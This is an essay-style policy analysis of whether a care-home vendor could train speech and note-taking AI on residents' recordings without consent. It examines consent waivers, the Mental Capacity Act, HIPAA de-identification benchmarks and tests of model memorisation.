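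On 31 May 2026 the opt-out rate was 5.62%, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. In the tracker's survey of 1,279 UK adults that month, 27% thought they had opted out, so many people apparently wrongly believe they have done so. Another 36% did not know they could. The rate responds to news. It was below 1% until a 2021 plan to collect GP records pushed it above 5%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. About 60,000 more people opted out in the four months before an August 2026 letter in which a minister blamed media interest in Palantir, the American company that supplies an NHS data platform.

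At the national rate, 56 of the 1,000 residents would opt out and the vendor could use the recordings of the other 944. If the vendor needed consent, it might get it from only 332, judging by the NYU answers. The additional recordings are the main attraction of a waiver, both for the vendor and for anyone who worries that a model trained only on people who agreed will serve the others badly.

Researchers have the same worry about opt-outs. Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, used national figures on age, sex and region, with hypothetical examples, to examine how uneven opt-outs could affect research. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) thinks the harm is exaggerated, arguing that researchers would have said so loudly if a separate opt-out, which patients register with their GP, had distorted the data collected during the pandemic. This is only an argument from silence, but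 researchers who noticed a problem would have had strong reasons to report it.

### A waiver for training on dementia notes

A South Korean hospital board has already waived consent for a project close to the vendor's. In *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model to predict from doctors' notes whether a patient would develop dementia. They used de-identified notes on about 3,000 patients with neurocognitive disorders whom Asan Medical Center treated between 2021 and 2023. They first trained the model to forecast a patient's scores on standard cognitive tests, then to predict the diagnosis. Given one patient who reached the dementia threshold and one who did not, the model rates the first as more likely to do so about 84% of the time.

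The board waived consent because the records were de-identified. It also restricted sending data outside the hospital, so the team could not compare its model with commercial ones that run on their makers' servers. The researchers translated the notes from Korean into English at the hospital, with a model they ran themselves.

The published ethics statement gives de-identification as the only reason for the waiver. It does not mention whether the team could have asked patients, many of whom returned for repeated visits and had not developed dementia, and it sets no conditions on what happens to the trained model. The project is therefore good evidence that a board will waive consent for training on the records of people with failing memories, but weak evidence that the vendor's application would meet the American criteria. Kim and colleagues also did a single study, published its results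 and kept the notes in-house, whereas the vendor would train every quarter and sell the resulting model.

### Foresight

Foresight was trained on the records of far more people, and its history shows the risk of approvals that cover a whole programme. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model to predict a patient's next medical event, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from November 2018 to December 2023. The researchers trained the model in NHS England's secure data environment, a computing system that lets them work with data but not take it out. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

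The project relied on neither patients' consent nor a section 251 decision about Foresight itself. The GP records came from a collection the government had ordered in 2020 for Covid purposes only. Researchers got access to them through an agreement between the NHS and a consortium of universities, under a programme led by Health Data Research UK. Merron told Parliament that this agreement let the consortium approve individual projects, subject to the programme's own oversight committee, which included an NHS representative. The NHS's independent data advisers reviewed the agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, but not the individual projects. According to medConfidential's complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the national opt-out did not apply because of an exemption for pandemic work.

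The researchers announced the Foresight model in May 2025. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs then said that nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid research were being used to train an AI model. NHS England replied that a group representing the GP profession had reviewed the agreement, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). According to Merron, that group last gave advice on it in July 2021 and Foresight did not start until 2023, so the group had approved the programme without knowing about the model. NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer investigated.

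It is disputed whether Foresight was Covid research. Its formal title referred to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the announcement promoted a general tool for predicting illness. RCGP (2025), the GPs' college, said doctors wanted to be sure the data were not "being used beyond its scope". According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the regulator found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was responsible for the data, and accepted NHS England's view that the project was for Covid purposes. medConfidential, which campaigns against the project, disputes that view. But the minister's answer confirms that no independent adviser reviewed Foresight before training began.

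The project has not restarted. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint stating that they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, before losing access, and that they had not yet asked to export any results. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that they have not submitted Foresight to the NHS's independent advisers since the pause, and that the regulator's report seems not to be public. It also reports that a new government direction in 2026 allows wider reuse of the GP data. A restarted project might therefore have firmer legal support than the original, although patients would be in much the same position.

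### The care-home application

The vendor would find it hardest to show that the research is impracticable without a waiver. Carers speak to residents many times a day, often with the vendor's tool running, and a company that can process recordings from every room can pay for a yearly conversation about consent with each of the 600 residents who have capacity. The cost or awkwardness of asking is not enough to meet the criterion, which concerns whether the research itself is practicable. A study of a rare side effect may fail if half the population is missing, but a company can improve a note-taking model with recordings from only some residents.

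The vendor's best reply is that it needs the other 400 because the current model misunderstands their speech. This could justify waiving consent for those 400 if nobody else had authority to decide for them, but not for their 600 neighbours. Before claiming that refusals would spoil the model, the vendor should also measure how well the model performs for the people who refused.

Vendors have a better case for a waiver with old archives. Suppose a vendor holds five-year-old recordings from a home that has since closed. Some residents have moved to places the vendor does not know, and tracing them would mean collecting new personal details, as the Arkansas board feared. But a board should check when the vendor first planned to train on the archive, because a vendor that could have asked residents in 2021 but waited until it had lost touch with them would have created the difficulty itself.

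Whether the vendor needs identifiable recordings depends on which model it wants to improve. It can probably use transcripts without names to train the model that writes notes. To train the model that recognises speech, it needs voices, which are harder to de-identify. A board could therefore refuse a waiver for the note-writing model and consider one for the speech recognition model.

The risk depends partly on what the model retains, since models can memorise training examples. For live recordings, this makes HIPAA's privacy test harder to meet. The vendor can promise to destroy the audio, but if the model can still reproduce what a resident said about her son, the vendor has not destroyed everything that identifies her. Nor can it safely promise not to pass the information on if it intends to deploy the model at hundreds of other organisations. A board would have to decide before training,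 when there is no finished model to test, but it could approve the training and forbid release until the vendor reports the results of tests for memorisation.

A waiver should also not harm residents' rights and welfare. Most of the NYU patients did not want the company to have their data. If residents feel the same way, a waiver would override the wishes of most of them without anyone asking, in the place where they live and depend on the staff. A board could at least require the vendor to exclude anyone who has objected.

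Telling residents afterwards would be easy in a care home, though it often goes badly in hospitals. Rahimzadeh and colleagues write that patients may not understand that their data trained an AI system, or may get only a general notice about research when they register. They encourage researchers to find better ways of telling people. The vendor could notify residents before each round and let them object. But if it can notify every resident, it will struggle to argue that it could not have asked for their consent.

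Under the American criteria, the vendor could cite better notes for everyone as the benefit to others. CAG would look more closely at how much of that benefit is public, since the homes would get a better tool but the vendor would keep the profit. In the Understanding Patient Data survey, about half of respondents supported NHS partnerships with universities, and 35% supported partnerships with technology companies. The vendor could improve its case by publishing what it learns about understanding impaired speech, so that residents of homes using competitors' tools benefit too.

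### Who would decide, and who pays them

An American board needs at least five members, including one scientist, one person whose main concerns are not scientific, and one with no other connection to the institution. It may invite outside experts, but it does not have to include anyone who understands how models are trained. A board used to reviewing surveys and blood tests might accept "the data are de-identified" as reason enough to waive consent, as the published reason for the Dementia-R1 waiver suggests. The rules also allow a faster procedure for minimal-risk studies of existing records, in which the chair or one experienced member can approve a waiver alone.

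British committees have a similar gap. The independent members of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data are lay members or specialists in ethics, information governance and statistics, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 5 June. None of the listed roles is for machine learning. One member declared some involvement with Foresight through her job at an NHS trust, and the group agreed that she could still join the discussion. The few people who understand such projects often work for organisations involved in them.

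Even without technical specialists, the group noticed that one application, about deaths after a heart-valve procedure, described the work as research, while an internal NHS form called it "service evaluation" and gave that as the reason for having no ethics review. The group did not support the application and wanted the label settled first. A careful outsider with no knowledge of AI could also notice if the care-home vendor labelled its work inconsistently to explain a missing ethics review.

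Another problem is that an American company without its own board can hire an independent one, which charges for each review. The fee does not depend on approval, but a board that often refuses may lose business to a more lenient one. University boards are under pressure too, because their colleagues' grants bring money to the university. NHS research ethics committees don't charge applicants, so they have no fees to lose by refusing. The United States could do something similar by having vendors pay into a common fund and assigning each application to a board the vendor did not choose.

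As under broad consent, no board would monitor the model after its release. Under the Common Rule, boards should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study as risks of that study. Minimal-risk studies that qualify for expedited review also don't usually need annual review. CAG's annual reviews are stronger, but they cover the use of patients' confidential information, and the vendor could argue that a finished model contains none.

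### Conditions for companies

Defenders of waivers can reply that boards already control commercial partners by attaching conditions. At the June 2025 meeting, for example, the advisory group noted a commercial aspect to an application from Our Future Health, a large British health research programme, to use NHS data to recruit volunteers, and supported it. CAG had made its support conditional on continuing patient involvement and wanted a report on it. Foresight's cloud suppliers never saw the data, and the Korean board kept patients' notes away from outside companies. Defenders can also argue that excluding all companies would shut out those best able to turn research into working tools.

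The reply is right about those arrangements, but they cover something different from what the vendor wants. In its recruitment programme, Our Future Health uses NHS data to invite people, who can then decide whether to join. In Foresight, Amazon and Databricks were suppliers with no claim on the model, and even the researchers could not take the trained model out of the secure environment. medConfidential argues that this should be the general rule for medical AI, with researchers testing models inside the environment and bringing out only what they have learned.

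The care-home vendor could work under that rule for some purposes. It could run its current tool on archived recordings in an environment that someone else controls, measure how often the tool mishears residents with dementia, and take away the error rates. A board could reasonably waive consent for that. Fine-tuning the shared model is different because the vendor would have to take the model out of that environment to sell it.

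## Who can decide for someone who lacks capacity or depends on the service?

The 400 residents who lack capacity cannot consent to the vendor's training. Research ethics has separate rules for them, and in England and Wales these are stricter than the rules for waiving consent. A committee must accept that the research needs to include people who lack capacity, and someone who speaks for each resident must have a say. The other 600 can decide for themselves but rely on the care homes, and the research rules protect them much less.

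### The Mental Capacity Act, step by step

Sections 30 to 34 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 contain the rules for England and Wales. Section 30 makes "intrusive" research on a person who lacks capacity unlawful unless a recognised committee has approved the project. Research is intrusive if doing it to someone with capacity would be unlawful without their consent, even if it involves no drugs or surgery. In *Mental Capacity Act*, guidance updated in May 2026, the Health Research Authority (HRA) counts interviews as intrusive, along with the processing of personal data where the law requires consent. It does not count research on data that cannot identify anyone or research with section 251 approval.

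The vendor could avoid these sections by removing identifying details or by calling its training product improvement. The HRA confirms that projects not classed as research need no approval under the Act. The Act doesn't define research, but the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, its statutory guidance, uses a definition much like the American one, so routine quarterly retraining would probably fall outside it too. (The Code dates from 2007, and the government has never updated it, according to *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy.)

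However, approval under section 30 also gives researchers legal authority to involve people who cannot agree. A vendor without that approval needs another lawful reason to use these people's confidential recordings.

If the vendor applied for approval to train on identifiable recordings, the application would go to an NHS ethics committee whose members have extra training in the Act. University ethics committees cannot approve this kind of research, so approval from an academic partner's own board would not be enough.

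The research must relate to a condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or to its treatment. *Section 30*, part of the Act's official explanatory notes, extends this to the condition's effects on health and daily life. A project on understanding speech in dementia would meet the test, but one on shortening notes would not. The shared model is a problem because most of the hospitals and clinics that would use it treat people without such conditions.

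The committee must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the research would be less effective if it included only people with capacity. The vendor can fairly argue this for speech, because advanced dementia changes how people talk. But some of the 600 will have had strokes or have early dementia, and the vendor should first find out how well a system trained on their recordings works.

The research must then either have the potential to benefit the person without a disproportionate burden, or aim to produce knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the same or a similar condition. In the second case, the risk must be negligible and the research must not significantly interfere with the person's privacy. The vendor would probably need this second route because, although the Code counts better social care as a direct benefit, most of the improvement would reach other people. Privacy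 would then be the main obstacle. According to the explanatory notes, research on existing medical notes can qualify, but a bedroom recording reveals far more than a note, and a company that keeps its findings secret produces knowledge only for itself.

If the committee approves, the vendor must take reasonable steps to find a "consultee" for each resident, meaning someone who cares for her unpaid or takes an interest in her welfare. The consultee, often a son or daughter, advises on whether she should take part and what she would have wanted. This is advice and not consent, but if the consultee thinks she would have refused, the vendor must leave her out. If nobody suitable is available, the vendor must nominate someone with no connection to the project. A paid carer can sometimes fill that role, but these carers use the vendor's tool all day, so a committee could reasonably rule them out.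 (Scotland has a separate Act, under which a guardian, welfare attorney or nearest relative signs a consent form.)

Consultees judge what the resident would have wanted, so surveys of patients are a rough guide to their likely advice. If the 400 residents would have answered as the NYU patients did after the fuller explanation, consultees would advise including 221 of them and leaving out 179. At 20 minutes each, the conversations would take about 133 hours.

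Under section 33, researchers may not do anything the person appears to object to, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise". They must respect earlier statements of her wishes, withdraw her without delay if she indicates in any way that she wants to stop, and assume that her interests outweigh those of science and society.

Including people who lack capacity in research takes a lot of work in a care home. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'* (Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues, 2019) studied monitoring technology in three English dementia homes, where most residents lacked capacity. After a consultee agreed, the researcher learned how each resident communicated and watched for signs of distress in every encounter. Two relatives declined to let him approach their family members because they thought it would be a burden.

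The vendor would have nobody in the room to see a resident object, and it would train its AI on a server weeks or months later, when she would have nothing to push away. The homes would have to treat her objection to the recording as an objection to training too, and carers would have to report it.

A commercial agreement like the ones Abridge publishes has almost no equivalent to these protections.

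| What the Act gives a resident who lacks capacity | What she has under a typical vendor contract |
|---|---|
| A recognised committee must approve the project first | The care home's signature |
| The research must relate to her condition | Any use the contract permits, and almost any use once the data are de-identified |
| Someone independent of the project advises on her wishes | The care home's promise that it has every permission the law requires |
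| Any sign that she objects ends her part in it | No right to enforce the contract |
| Her interests outweigh those of science and society | No equivalent |

### When capacity changes, and after death

Section 34 covers people who lose capacity during a project, but only if the project began before section 30 took effect in 2007. For newer research, the HRA holds that consent does not survive the loss of capacity. Asking the 600 residents now about continuing after incapacity would therefore be of limited use. If a woman agrees in January and loses capacity in May, her agreement could still cover the recordings from January to May, provided she specifically allowed their later use. For recordings made after that, the vendor would need approval under section 30 and a consultee's advice. Her earlier statement would be good evidence of her wishes but would not count as consent.

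A person may also regain capacity, as when a resident confused by an infection in April can decide for herself again in June. Under the HRA's guidance, the vendor would then have to explain the project to her, ask for her consent, and destroy her data if she refused to let it keep them. The vendor would do better to wait, because a quarterly training round is never urgent for the resident, and the Code advises putting off a decision that is not urgent if the person may regain capacity.

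The number of residents who can't decide, put at 400, also depends on how the choice is explained. The Act presumes that people have capacity for each particular decision and requires that they get help to make it where practicable. The Code suggests simple language, pictures and a time when the person feels relaxed. Ten pages of legal terms would probably leave more than 400 residents unable to decide, and a short conversation might leave fewer. But the conversation would have to include the awkward facts, such as that the vendor keeps the trained model after the recordings are gone.

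The law protects care home residents' recordings less after they die. Neither the GDPR nor the Act's research rules cover people who have died. The duty of confidentiality in English law can continue after death, but a bereaved family is unlikely to know that a training round is coming. The homes could treat a resident's last answer, or her consultee's last advice, as still binding after her death, as the NHS does with the national opt-out.

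### American representatives and children

The United States has no equivalent of these sections. HHS supplements the Common Rule with subparts on pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, on prisoners and on children, but has none for adults who lack capacity. It proposed rules for people institutionalised with mental disabilities in 1978 but never adopted them. An ethics board must add safeguards when participants are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as people with impaired decision-making, but the regulation does not specify which ones.

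Under the US federal rule, a "legally authorized representative" can consent for the person. State law determines who that is, but many states have laws only on treatment decisions, not on research. Where no law applies, an institution can use its own policy on who may consent to ordinary care. A daughter in the United States could therefore consent for her mother, while in England she could only advise. But the US rule does not require that the research relate to the mother's condition or that researchers stop when she resists.

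HIPAA also lets a personal representative sign an authorisation, if state law allows that person to make the resident's health care decisions. The representative's authority covers information relevant to that role. Whether it extends to improving a product for other customers is debatable.

Children have more protection. A board sorts studies by risk, and research on existing recordings would usually fall into the lowest category, "not greater than minimal risk". These studies normally need one parent's permission and, if the child is old enough to give it, the child's agreement, called assent. Failing to object does not count as assent. Riskier studies must offer the child a direct benefit or, if the added risk is minor, be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's condition. Other studies need approval from the head of the department.

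The children's rules suit a study with an end date better than a vendor that trains every quarter. If a parent agreed for a ten-year-old, the vendor could complete 32 rounds of training before the child turned 18. Researchers who still use identifiable data after that birthday need the person's own consent or a waiver. A vendor can also avoid the children's rules in the same ways it can avoid the rest of the Common Rule.

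### Why "best interests" does not stretch to training

Care homes make many decisions for people who lack capacity. In England and Wales, they decide in the person's "best interests", after considering the person's wishes and consulting those close to them. A manager might assume they could approve the vendor's AI training in the same way.

A best interests decision can support monitoring for safety. Care Protect, a British company, puts motion-triggered cameras in care homes. In *Submission to the Committee for Health*, the company's evidence to the Northern Ireland Assembly, Farmer (2025) explains that cameras in private rooms stay off until the resident consents in writing or staff complete a best interests decision. Staff must show that less restrictive options are unsuitable and that the resident cannot reliably report harm. In one 24-bed dementia unit, monthly reports of harm, near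 misses and training needs fell from an average of 54 to 20 over nine months. These are the company's own figures, with no comparison unit, but they concern the safety of the people on camera.

A resident gains almost nothing from having her own recordings in a training set. If the vendor left her out of the April round, the other residents' recordings would still produce a model nearly as good, and her carers would still use it to write her notes. So it is hard to see how including her could be in her best interests. Even if reusing existing recordings hardly adds to the intrusion, as the vendor might argue, a small intrusion with no benefit to her is still not in her interests.

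If everyone reasoned this way, nobody who lacked capacity would contribute to knowledge that helps others, which is a good reason to have separate research rules. The Code lists research as one of two exceptions to best interests, and Swansea University's guidance for care home staff, *Capacity to consent*, states that best interests procedures do not apply to decisions about taking part. Parliament allowed people who lack capacity to take part in research for others' benefit, but only with the safeguards of the committee, the consultee and the right to stop. A vendor that used best interests to approve training would be using their records without those safeguards.

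The Act's general protection for carers doesn't help the vendor either, because it covers acts "in connection with the care or treatment" of the person (Mental Health Law Online, *MCA 2005 s5*). An attorney appointed under the Act must also act in the person's best interests, so the same objection would apply if a son signed the vendor's form as attorney.

A vendor might instead try to rely on a June 2026 UK Supreme Court ruling, but that ruling concerns the right to liberty and does not change the research rules or data protection law. The court overruled *Cheshire West*, its 2014 decision on when care arrangements deprive people of their liberty. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Beyond Capacity* (2026), the court decided that "valid consent" to confinement does not depend on a strict test of legal capacity and requires a wider look at the person's own thoughts. Three charities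 involved in the case called this "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", Local Government Lawyer reported. The vendor could argue that a resident who seems happy with the microphone has agreed in the same sense, but her contentment with a device in her room is weak evidence that she agrees to a use she cannot see.

Michael (2026) reported in *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* that care services in Ireland will have to declare where and why they use CCTV, and review technology they already have. A similar requirement for audio would make it harder for a home to install microphones for care notes and later let a vendor train AI on the recordings without telling anyone.

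### Able to decide, but dependent

The 600 residents with capacity don't need a consultee, and the law generally accepts their agreement unless there is evidence of pressure. English councils are less confident about consent. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on work by the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), which advises care services. SCIE spoke to four technology suppliers and two sector organisations, then held a session in August 2026 for 54 people from councils and adult social care. Consent was the most prominent theme. Contributors worried that it may not be meaningful when people rely on services, are unsure what the AI is doing or have less power than the person asking. They also wanted guidance on using AI when someone lacks the capacity to agree or object.

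SCIE describes the report as an intelligence briefing, not formal research, so it does not show how common these doubts are. Government guidance is only beginning to appear. In late September, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), its best-practice guide for care providers.

The contributors asked whether councils should sometimes rely on a statutory duty or public task instead of consent. The question is sensible for note-taking, because a council must assess people's needs and keep records, and asking for consent may falsely suggest that they can refuse. But no council has a duty to improve a vendor's product, so consent would still matter for training the vendor's AI.

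They also noticed that people may accept technology more readily later in care than at an earlier, preventive stage. People with greater needs may find it more useful, but they may also feel less able to refuse. Either reason could explain a high rate of agreement among care-home residents.

People rarely need to be threatened to feel this pressure. A therapy patient with full capacity may agree because he doesn't want to lose a therapist it took him a year to find. Someone texting a crisis line at night is in an even weaker position, as were the users of Crisis Text Line, an American helpline that shared conversation data with a company. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, a 2026 review, points out that nurses often have to help with consent as well as provide care. The person asking for consent may therefore also be the person the resident depends on.

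Research rules offer some useful precedents. The Common Rule requires investigators to seek consent in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. The American rules for research on prisoners go further by requiring a review board to have adequate assurance that parole boards will not take participation into account. Care homes differ from prisons, but the people in charge of them also control much of residents' daily life.

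The care homes could keep the answers about AI training from the people who give care. Carers do not need to know who has refused to let their records be used, because a refusal takes effect on the vendor's servers. The independent adviser who holds the yearly conversations could send the answers straight to the vendor in coded form. The vendor should also not pay the homes for each resident who agrees, and the homes should not discount fees in return for agreement, since either incentive would give someone a reason to press for a yes.

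### Relatives, visitors and carers

A consultee's advice covers only the resident. A daughter who advises that her mother would have agreed has not given her own consent, although the microphone may record them both during regular visits. If a young grandson visits too, a parent would have to decide for him.

Recordings can also contain information about people who were not present. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, 10 of 17 Toronto family doctors reported unintended content in the notes their AI scribes wrote, such as casual remarks about family members. Deleting a remark from the note does not remove it from the audio or the transcript. In a care home, a resident might talk about her son's drinking or a neighbour's debts. Under European law, the son and the neighbour have rights over that information if it identifies them, but they have no way of knowing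 that it exists.

Carers have the least chance to avoid the microphone. Hall and colleagues cite American research showing that workers can rarely leave a monitored space, because they must provide care wherever residents need it. Staff in the English homes also tended to believe rumours that managers were using the technology to judge their performance, even when this was untrue. A carer's consent is doubtful for much the same reason as a resident's, because her employer bought the tool.

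The vendor could reduce the problem by training only on one-to-one conversations in residents' rooms and deleting speech from anyone who has not agreed. Software that separates speakers makes mistakes, particularly when people talk over each other, so staff would have to check samples. Separating speakers also would not remove what a resident says about other people.

### The cost of leaving people out

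All these protections make it harder to train on data from the people for whom the tools work least well, which could leave the 400 with poor notes. Under the Act, a committee has to weigh that risk when it decides whether research without these people would be as effective.

Excluding people who lack capacity from research can harm them. The Code gives the example of research on people with Down's syndrome, many of whom cannot consent. This research showed that they are more likely than others to develop dementia early, and that the changes in their brains resemble those in Alzheimer's disease, which helped doctors choose treatments. *Protecting and empowering adults with capacity affecting conditions* (2023), which includes interviews with ethics committee members and researchers, treats taking part in research as a way to further people's right to good health care.

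AI developers often test with healthier people first. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested a voice assistant with 80 older adults over three days and left more clinically vulnerable people for a later stage. That is reasonable in a first study, but a company could start selling a product before testing it with them.

There is some evidence that such tools perform worse for people outside their training data. In *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026), Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans warn that fall detectors calibrated on younger or healthier bodies may misread how frail people move. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues reported that in 2023 OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts. This happened disproportionately to people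 whose speech has longer silences, a common symptom of aphasia (language difficulty, often after a stroke). Newer systems may do better, but an invented complaint or meal in a care note could still harm a resident who cannot correct it.

The closest real test to the invented case took place in Austrian nursing homes. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that drafts care notes from recordings of carers and residents. The team worked with 24 care workers and 19 residents over 15 months and made 40 recordings of real care. Every summary contained something useful, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant content and sometimes incorrect inferences. Real use also revealed privacy and autonomy requirements that earlier design stages had missed.

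These findings support testing and improving the tools with people who have dementia. They are weaker support for the vendor's plan, because the Austrian team found the problems using 40 recordings, and none of the findings shows that a company must train on hundreds of people's everyday conversations without their agreement.

The vendor could begin with a separate study of perhaps 60 of the 400 residents, with committee approval, consultees and someone present who knows each resident's signs of distress. Dementia takes many forms, as Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues stress, so the group should include people with different diagnoses, accents and stages of illness. They also argue that people with dementia and their carers should help design such tools. Residents in the early stages could help decide what the study records.

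The study should test the trained model on recordings from participants whose data wasn't used in training. Suppose the current model gets one word in four wrong for these residents. If training on 40 participants cut that to one in eight for the other 20, the vendor would have evidence for a larger study. If it made no difference, the vendor would have no reason to record the remaining 340 for training. The vendor should publish the error rates either way. It should also give the homes the improved speech model at no extra charge and use the model only for people with similar conditions, since the Act's test depends on that connection. The ordinary quarterly rounds would leave out all 400 residents.

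## Do de-identification or later withdrawal take a person out of the model?

If the ordinary rounds leave out the 400 residents who lack capacity, the vendor will still want the recordings of the other 600. Under research rules, researchers can protect people in their position by removing identifying details, or those people can withdraw. Both options depend on someone being able to find a person's data and change or delete it. After training, whatever the model has learned from a resident is spread across its weights, where nobody can look it up.

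### HIPAA's two methods

HIPAA's "safe harbor" method requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier for patients and their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, street addresses, telephone numbers, record numbers and all dates tied to the person, except the year. Ages over 89 become "90 or older", which would affect many care-home residents. The last category covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

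If the vendor relies on an expert instead, the expert judges how likely it is that a recipient of the data could identify a person, using any other information reasonably available to that recipient. HHS sets no figure for the "very small" risk that the rule allows and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular licence, so two experts could disagree about the same recordings. The method can still let a vendor keep details such as dates if few people will have access to the data.

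Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the process as having a legal rather than a technical purpose. HIPAA's two de-identification methods determine whether the law still covers a dataset, and neither includes a test of a model that a vendor later trains on it.

### Why conversation is harder than a table

A vendor can delete the column of names from a table of patients. But free text can contain a name anywhere, along with family circumstances and treatment choices, as *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out. Details in the text that are harmless separately can also identify someone when combined. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, cite a case from Washington State, where hospital discharge data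 included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. Researchers still matched 35 of 81 people named in news reports to their records.

Everyday talk contains even more of these details. A resident might tell her carer about the bakery she ran by the harbour until the flood, and about the son who played cricket for the county. Running a bakery is not among the identifiers that safe harbor lists, but many people in the town could identify her from it. To remove such details, the software would have to recognise that a story identifies someone, which often takes local knowledge.

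A vendor can cut a resident's name out of an audio recording, but anyone who knows her may still recognise her voice. Disguising her voice risks changing the pauses and slurred sounds that a speech model needs to learn from people who have had a stroke, so the most useful recordings for that model are among the hardest to de-identify. If the software transcribes a surname wrongly, a program that searches the transcript for names may also miss it and leave the correct name in the audio.

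### How many identifiers get through

Researchers usually test de-identification tools on documents in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. Recall is the share of those identifiers that the tool found, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers.

In Oxford, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues tested nine de-identification tools on 3,650 hospital reports (*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, 2025). The best overall, a Microsoft service, found 95.0% of the identifying words, while clinicians checked against each other found 98.6%. Palacios and colleagues compared eight general language models with older tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. The language model with the best balance of recall and precision, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of identifiers. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*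 (2026) reports 99% for small models fine-tuned on hospital notes. *ClinFly* describes a tool that removed 443 of 449 identifiers from 50 medical reports.

Suppose a quarter's recordings from all 1,000 residents contained 500,000 identifiers, or five to six per resident per day. If the vendor's de-identification software missed 1%, 5,000 would remain.

| Tool or reader | Identifiers found | Missed out of 500,000 |
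|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned models, *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* | 99% | 5,000 |
| ClinFly | 98.7% | 6,700 |
| Clinicians, Kuo and colleagues | 98.6% | 7,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Palacios and colleagues | 96.0% | 20,000 |
| Microsoft's service, Kuo and colleagues | 95.0% | 25,000 |
| OpenMed, an older type of tool, Palacios and colleagues | 80.1% | 99,500 |
| pyDeid, which relies on rules, *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* | 68% | 160,000 |

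Even if 99% of identifiers were removed, an average of five per resident would remain each quarter. If the errors fell at random, only about seven of the 1,000 residents would have none left in their recordings. In practice, errors cluster on unusual names and local terms, so more residents would have none left and some would have many.

Most missed identifiers would not reveal who a patient is. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, and a date left in a note reveals little. But three of the six identifiers that ClinFly missed were a mother's maiden name, which reveals much more.

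These percentages are also uncertain because the people who mark identifiers in the test documents miss some. Palacios and colleagues rechecked the ten notes where the models and the human markers disagreed most, and added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. The markers had therefore missed about 13% of the identifiers now known in those notes, although the rate across ordinary notes is probably lower. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models for de-identification, found no standard test data or measures, so the rows of the table are only roughly comparable. All the results come from written clinical documents. In the Oxford study, GPT-4's combined score for recall and precision was 0.95 on tissue reports that followed a template but 0.67 on free-form X-ray reports, and care-home conversation has even less structure than an X-ray report.

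A vendor can improve the results by adapting the tool to each site or by combining tools. The best Texas model missed 211 identifiers, and 61 were local terms such as abbreviations for the hospital and names of its buildings. Once the researchers told it to look for these terms, it caught 48 of the 61. The care-home group could supply the names and nicknames of its residents, staff and nearby streets, but a vendor that pools recordings from hundreds of customers would need a list from each one. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that a language model and a specialised clinical tool together found more identifiers than either alone, because they made different mistakes.

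Adapting a tool can make it worse at finding some identifiers. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned one tool, its recall rose from 24% to 99% for telephone numbers but fell from 98% to 79% for names. A tool can also reach high recall by deleting far too much. One small language model found 99% of the identifying words, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifiers. Another added invented medical history. A vendor that trained on the output of either model would teach its own model to write bad notes.

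### What a model can retain

If 5,000 identifiers remain, the danger depends on whether the model memorises them, meaning it stores particular training examples in a way that lets someone detect or reproduce them. Researchers can check whether a model repeats passages from its training data. They can also run a membership test, which tries to tell whether a given person was in the data, or see whether the model reveals a sensitive fact that the prompt left out.

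In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) built six tests of this kind and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on a public set of de-identified hospital records. The model uses coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, to predict what will come next in a patient's record.

To test for sensitive facts, the researchers gave the model part of a patient's record, removed every code directly related to a sensitive condition, and sampled many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. When the model had only basic facts such as age, they flagged nobody. When it had the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness, 162 for substance abuse and 23 for infectious disease, and 72%, 58% and 41% of those flags were correct, respectively.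 The test identified only 11% of the patients who had a mental illness, and a smaller share of those with the other two conditions.

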